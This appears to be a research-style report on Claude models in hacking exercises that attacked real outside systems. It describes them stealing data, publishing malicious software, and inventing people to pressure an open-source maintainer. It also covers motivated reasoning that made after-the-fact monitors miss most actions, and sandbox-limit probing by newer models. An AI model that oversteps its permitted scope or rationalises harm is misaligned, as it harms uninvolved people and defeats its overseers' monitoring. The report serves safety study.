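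In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as serious. The known incidents now total seven runs by four models.

| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test | What it wrote about the target | How the attack ended |
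|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Simulated | The session ran out of time |
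| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files | Simulated, and later real | The model stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | Part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

Seven runs are too few to estimate a rate. Dividing seven by 141,006 would not give one either, because the agents in most of the 141,006 runs probably never came across a real system.

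### Whether the target was real and whether attacking it was allowed

Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company's system was real, but this never made it stop. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

Anthropic later replayed part of one run and questioned Opus 4.7. The model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

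When the researchers also showed the model a record that the company had existed for years, it acted against the site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's mistake was therefore about permission, and teaching it to recognize real systems would not have helped because it already did.

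Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. It noticed early on that it might be on the open internet, and wrote that publishing its software there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later concluded that the environment was staged. It did not recognize the authorities that certified its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof of staging. A model's training data end some time before people use it, so the correct date can look like the future. When security companies' scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

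The internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It searched for the machine, reached the internet, tested whether what it saw was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed neighboring machines were targets set up for other competitors. Much later it recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

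In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. Anthropic's later tests weaken that evidence. When researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would probably stop within about 130 actions, but if its choices were correlated, it might never stop.

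The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a configuration error kept the command for ending the task from working. It tried seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a penalty-free way to end the task, that model quit every time, within four turns of losing its target, so a working exit might have prevented some of the harm.

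### The same commands work in both places

The artifact view relies on a clear line between simulated and real environments. A robot policy that depends on faulty simulated contact fails on real hardware, but a language-model agent working through a command line can use a stolen password on a real server just as it would on a simulated one. A habit that was harmless in thousands of exercises can therefore cause harm the first time an exercise is connected to a real system, even if the agent does not intend to exploit anything.

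Training may make the confusion more likely. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites and applications. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that the setting was fake. In one example, the model justified buying a ticket with a colleague's payment card by noting, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that such training could bias models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. But these excuses became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have reinforced them.

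Some bias of this kind would be reasonable. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 environments an agent works in are simulated, and it sees a sign that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance that it is on the real internet rises only to about 1%. Three independent signs of that strength would raise it to about 50%. Mythos 5 saw many more than three signs, though they were not independent. Even a small chance of attacking a stranger's computer is a reason to stop and check, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

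### Bad testing, honest mistake or motivated reasoning

The simplest explanation, that the testers made an error, accounts for how the agents reached real systems but is a poor explanation of why they attacked them. Anthropic wrote in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* similarly places the problem in the supply chain for tests, because one partner built all the exercises. However, Mythos 5 also attacked real targets in tests by the UK's AISI, which had given agents internet access on purpose.

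In those tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI also made mistakes, and in some runs its instructions led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

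Mythos 5 may also have sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July but retracted it in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the model said about its own beliefs. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue, which AISI calls "motivated reasoning".

When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the run on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1%. This comparison overstates the bias, because the copies had not seen the exercise or the false assurance that there was no internet access, and an honest reasoner would have given that assurance some weight.

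The replays are more convincing because they let researchers compare what the model said with what it did. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its software, researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. If believing it was in a simulation had driven the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common.

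Mythos 5's beliefs about whether the host was real still affected its behavior to some extent. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live and on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found an even weaker response to evidence in the AISI case. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to this summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every replay, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked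 in 3 of 25 replays.

Where a warning appears may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The line about a live host was recent, whereas AISI's edits were in a summary of past work. The model's own recent actions seem to make it more likely to continue in the same direction, which can bias its reasoning without any deliberate deception. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, and tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak hints of unstated doubt.

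Motivated reasoning is the best explanation of Mythos 5's behavior, but it fits the other models less well. Opus 4.7 made a careless assumption about permission and largely gave up the attack when something contradicted that assumption. The internal model misread much of its evidence, but it did run tests and admitted the bias when researchers asked about it.

This kind of reasoning can also mislead monitors. An Anthropic monitoring system that reads transcripts after the fact would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's explanations led it to treat everything as simulated. With the explanations removed, it flagged about half of them.

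Most of the evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and other language models did much of the grading. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was separate and based only on that risk report.

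### Newer models in simulated replicas

Anthropic tested newer models in simulated exercises that had no solution inside the permitted scope and an imitation internet outside that scope. It counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 similar scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

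| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both studies, but the results for the newer models differ widely. Anthropic counted more kinds of behavior, and the program running its exercises tried to provoke misconduct. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them would attack someone in ordinary use.

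The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about generalizing, since a model that recognizes a simulation might behave well on the real internet. That is hard to rely on, because Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that its environment was simulated.

Good results are also hard to interpret. In just 2% of runs of AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was taking a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The newer Claude models did so far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had become safer or better at recognizing such tests.

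Two further experiments bear on whether this behavior occurs only in hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing the limits of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. This supports the exploitability view, because gaming artificial tasks had made the model more willing to attack what the scenario presented as an outside company.

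Training can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic has tasks that a model cannot finish because of a real obstacle, and it rewards the model only for accepting this. The company left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made models lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.
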